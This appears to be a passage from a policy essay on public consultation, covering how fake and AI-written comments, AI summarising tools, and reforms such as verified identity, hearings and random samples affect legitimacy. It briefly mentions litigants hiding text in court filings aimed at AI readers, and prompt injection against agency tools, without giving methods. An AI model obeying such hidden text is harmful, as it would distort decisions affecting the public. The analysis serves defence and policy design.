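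An election counts all preferences equally, since voters don't have to explain themselves. A federal rule gets its legitimacy from an open process in which the agency sets out its facts, considers alternatives and answers criticism. A comment that states only a preference gives the agency nothing to answer. Farina and her co-authors apply this reasoning even to rules that depend largely on values. If they are right, a fake form letter misleads the agency very little, because a real one would also have carried little weight.

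They acknowledge that this standard puts individuals, small businesses and local governments at a disadvantage against national corporations, because informed participation requires reading long, technical documents.

Mendelson (2012) disagrees about how much preferences should count. The Administrative Procedure Act lets the public submit "views" as well as data and arguments, and many rules involve choices that no data can settle, such as how to balance recreation against mining on public land. She doesn't want a plebiscite either, but she argues in *Should Mass Comments Count?* that a large volume of comments could prompt an agency to think harder about an issue.

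Mendelson gives the example of airbag switches. During the Clinton administration, people wrote to the Department of Transportation asking to be allowed to turn off their airbags, largely because of unfounded fears. The department held focus groups and decided that a public information campaign would be better than letting everyone switch them off. The letters changed what the department did without deciding the outcome. Fake volume can therefore do harm even under Mendelson's modest view of what numbers are for, because if the letters had been fake, the department could have spent public money correcting a fear that few people had.

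Another reply is that comments also reach people beyond career staff. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposed the net neutrality repeal, points out in ProMarket (2021) that political appointees and members of Congress care whether a proposal is popular. Congress can overturn a rule, and lopsided comments can shape press coverage. He cites the broadband industry's willingness to pay for "cover". That is good evidence that the sponsors thought the number of comments mattered, but they may have been wrong.

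*Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns, tests the point more directly by checking whether coalitions of lobbying groups got the policy they wanted on a random sample of rules. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups mobilised the public, and coalitions with more support from legislators won more often. But there was little evidence that the campaigns increased a coalition's chance of success. Public interest groups ran most of the campaigns, while legislators tended to side with business-led coalitions. The study also describes earlier research on 1,049 campaigns across 22 EPA rules. The agency mentioned detailed comments more often than form letters, and its changes to the rules matched the detailed comments better.

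These results can't rule out a direct effect, because groups may decide whether to campaign based on their chances of winning. They also concern campaigns in general, and a fake one could have a different effect. Still, they support the sceptics' case about federal staff. That case is much weaker for a board whose members vote, such as the southern California air board that rejected the heating rules. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator behind California's bill on AI comments, was clearly trying to learn something from the volume of comments when he asked Planning Magazine, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

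Reporters also cite comment counts, as they did with the "500,000" comments on the White House grants rule. Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who answered public comments, say the law doesn't require agencies to consider volume, but they think a count can still serve as a "social barometer". The Federalist Society notes that the public tends to see commenting as a vote. Regulations.gov does little to correct this, since it displays the words "let your voice be heard" and a comment total for each docket. Farina and her colleagues argue that a government shouldn't actively encourage participation it doesn't value. By that standard, an agency that ignores comment counts has no good reason to advertise them.

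### Unequal skill at writing for a machine

Using AI to read submissions could make consultation less equal by rewarding people who understand the tool. A trade association can gain an advantage honestly by paying someone to learn how such software sorts text and drafting its comment to suit. A retired mechanic who writes four rambling pages, with his one important observation on page three, probably doesn't know that software will read them. Tools may also handle some kinds of language worse than others. The Brennan Center warns that a conversational system might struggle with certain accents or vernacular languages, which could affect poor communities most.

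Human readers have never treated comments equally. Mendelson points out that well-funded groups already spend heavily on professional drafting. According to the Brennan Center, regulators tend to discount comments about values and favour a few detailed technical ones, often from industry. Many people who write to government get no response. In one test, public offices did not reply to around 40% of questions about applying for public housing.

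AI can reduce some of this inequality by helping both commenters and agencies. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the early months of ChatGPT, suggests that someone could tell a chatbot she supports a fireworks rule because fireworks frighten small children and pets, and have it write an organised comment. The GW Regulatory Studies Center saw nothing inherently wrong with such help, because people may use whatever tools they like to express their views. Agencies can use software to process every comment when staff have time for only a few, and the Brennan Center thinks this could lead regulators to consider more comments about values.

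A chatbot can add headings to the mechanic's letter and move his observation to the first page, but it can't provide the survey of costs that an association can commission. The people who most need this help may also be the least likely to use it.

AI reading seems likely to help people whose letters would otherwise have gone unread, and to hurt those whose letters a careful official would have understood. The size of each group probably varies by agency. An office could test its tool by taking 50 points from an old docket and writing each one twice, as a lawyer would and as an ordinary resident might. If the tool reports 48 of the points in the lawyer's version but only 35 in the resident's, the office has a problem that overall accuracy scores wouldn't reveal.

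### What experiments say about officials and the public

There is little evidence about how officials treat AI-written messages. State legislators in the 2020 experiment answered GPT-3's emails almost as often as those written by people. Some legislators said that inconsistencies helped them identify suspicious messages, but the Brennan Center notes that newer models make fewer such mistakes. The experiment measured replies, so it doesn't show how much weight legislators would give a message they knew AI had written for a real constituent.

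Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested the public's view more directly in *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E‐Rulemaking*, using two online experiments with 149 and 250 Americans. Participants read a proposed federal rule on who counts as a firearms dealer, followed by comments. Some saw only unique comments, while others also saw repetitive ones. In the second experiment, participants also learned whether the agency used people, AI or both to review and filter comments. They then rated their trust in the agency, the legitimacy of the resulting rule and their willingness to comment, on scales from 1 to 5.

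The researchers had expected repetitive comments to put off the most engaged people, but they did not find this in either experiment. In the second, the choice between human and AI filtering also had no clear overall effect. Ratings of the rule's legitimacy instead varied with how involved people felt in the issue, averaging 3.10 among the least engaged and 3.90 among the most engaged.

This is weaker evidence that people don't mind AI than it may seem. With about 80 participants per filtering method, the second experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 points, half the gap between the least and most engaged. Particular combinations of engagement, repetition and filtering also seemed to matter, but the most engaged group had only 51 people, or eight or nine for each combination. Participants were reacting to a description, and the AI's job was to remove offensive,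 duplicate or irrelevant comments. Someone who learned that a model had left out her own letter, or that a stranger had used her name, might react very differently.

### When real people look fake

Fake comments can hurt real commenters even if they persuade no one. Brookings uses an idea from game theory to argue that officials who can't distinguish genuine comments from malicious ones may discount them all. Suppose a docket contains 1,000 real letters and 3,000 fakes. An official who knows the proportions but can't tell the letters apart might reasonably give each a quarter of its normal weight, so the real writers would lose three quarters of their influence. US law doesn't let an agency dismiss every comment this way, but officials can still read them with less interest.

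Dylan Plummer, the Sierra Club campaigner who worries that new safeguards will discourage people, also told Planning Magazine that more AI comments will make all comments less credible. He called the combination a "race to the bottom". Plummer opposes the suspect emails, so he has a reason to present the threat as serious, but an official who has learned to distrust 20,000 emails for gas heating may be just as suspicious of 20,000 from Sierra Club members.

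When the inflated count on the grants rule came to light, it gave the rule's defenders an easy reason to dismiss genuine opposition. An analysis in Tech Policy Press of about 51,000 comments posted by early July found that 94% opposed the rule. Only about one in eight of the opposing comments came from a form-letter campaign, while support for the rule was almost entirely organised. The opposition was large and appeared mostly individual, although the analysts may have missed some form letters reworded by a chatbot if they identified them by their wording.

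Organisation isn't evidence of fraud. *Public Pressure* finds that most comments on federal rules belong to organised campaigns and compares them to signatures on a petition. Feld objects to reports that treat genuine and fraudulent mass comments as a single problem, because people who took the trouble to write then learn that their government regards them as a nuisance. His criticism of the Administrative Conference's consultants is somewhat unfair, since they analysed the types of comment separately. But their summary lists damage to public perceptions of legitimacy as a risk common to every type, although a campaign of real people who agreed to sign need not damage anyone's trust.

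People who make submissions can also be suspicious of the AI that reads them. The Connecticut litigant and the Brazilian lawyer in the civil servant's appeal both defended their hidden text by questioning whether courts had considered their arguments. Those explanations are self-serving, but someone who breaks the rules can still have a reasonable complaint that their arguments weren't read. Few Brazilian judges systematically disclose their use of AI, so a lawyer there often can't tell whether software has handled a case. A court that punishes hidden text should also say whether a model read the file and who checked the output. Otherwise, other people will still doubt that courts consider their arguments, even though the punishment has stopped one lawyer.

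### What each reform would gain and give up

Proposals for repairing public participation tend to improve one kind of legitimacy at the expense of another.

| Reform | Informed decisions | Equal consideration | Public belief in fairness | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Little gain, and some insiders stay silent | One person can't pose as thousands | Probably helps, unless people fear exposure | Anonymity and easy access |
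| More in-person hearings | Officials can ask questions | Favours people with free time nearby | Speakers can see who is listening | Reach |
| Random samples of citizens | Good on opinion, poor on specialist facts | Everyone has a similar chance of selection | Depends on trust in the organiser | The right to speak uninvited, if samples replace comments |
| AI summaries that commenters can correct | Recovers lost points | Favours people who check | Probably the largest gain | Time, and secrecy about the tool's output |
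| Less AI reading | Prevents injection, but staff may skim | Depends on whose letters staff read | May reassure some people | Speed and coverage |

Requiring verified identity would stop fake submitters, but it wouldn't stop real ones from submitting fabricated evidence, such as made-up fire test results. It would also silence some people with inside knowledge. It therefore suits a body that counts responses better than one that looks for evidence.

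AI can't easily fake attendance at a public hearing. A sponsor can still pay people to attend, but paying 20,000 people would cost far more than sending 20,000 emails. Hearings also let an official ask the company which laboratory ran its tests. But they exclude many of the people who were able to take part through online comments. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to hybrid commenting, mentions people with caring responsibilities, shift work or disabilities. Choosing better times and places helps, but a national rule would require hearings at a large number of venues.

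Random samples are the best way to find out what the public thinks, because a manipulator can't choose who gets asked. A well-run survey of 1,000 people measures opinion to within about three percentage points, while 20,000 volunteers may not be representative of the public. A citizens' panel also gives its members information and time to discuss it, which Farina and her colleagues say can produce informed preferences. But false evidence could also get into the briefing written for the panel.

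A random sample is also likely to miss knowledge that few people have. If the country has 40,000 garage owners among roughly 270 million adults, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a one-in-seven chance of including one. The agency could survey garage owners directly, but it would first have to realise that they know something it doesn't, and it finds that out through open comments. An agency can therefore keep the docket for evidence and use a sample to measure opinion, which would leave much less to gain from inflating the docket.

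Letting commenters correct published AI summaries would address the most worrying failure, in which a comment is lost without anyone noticing. After the deadline, the agency could publish its tool's summary of each submission and allow two weeks for corrections. The garage association would see that its survey of ventilation costs was missing and tell the agency before it finished the rule. Outsiders could also check the overall results, as the analysts of the grants docket did with a public dashboard.

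This would delay every rule, and some commenters would use the correction period to argue their case again. People with lawyers would check more carefully than people without, so staff should themselves check a sample of comments from individuals. The summaries would also show manipulators whether an attempt had worked, too late to try again in the same docket but in time for the next one. That risk seems acceptable for a public consultation, where the comments are mostly public anyway, but it would not be for a records office with confidential files.

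Using less AI removes the machine that prompt injection targets, but does nothing about forged names, invented studies or fake volume. At three minutes each, the roughly 165,000 comments posted on the grants rule would take more than 8,000 hours to read, or over four years for one full-time reader. An agency without enough staff time would go back to skimming, sampling or hiring contractors. Reading everything by hand may well be the simplest defence for a permit office with 30 applications a month. But if an agency gave up the tool for a docket the size of the grants rule and didn't hire readers, most people's letters would probably get even less attention than they do now.
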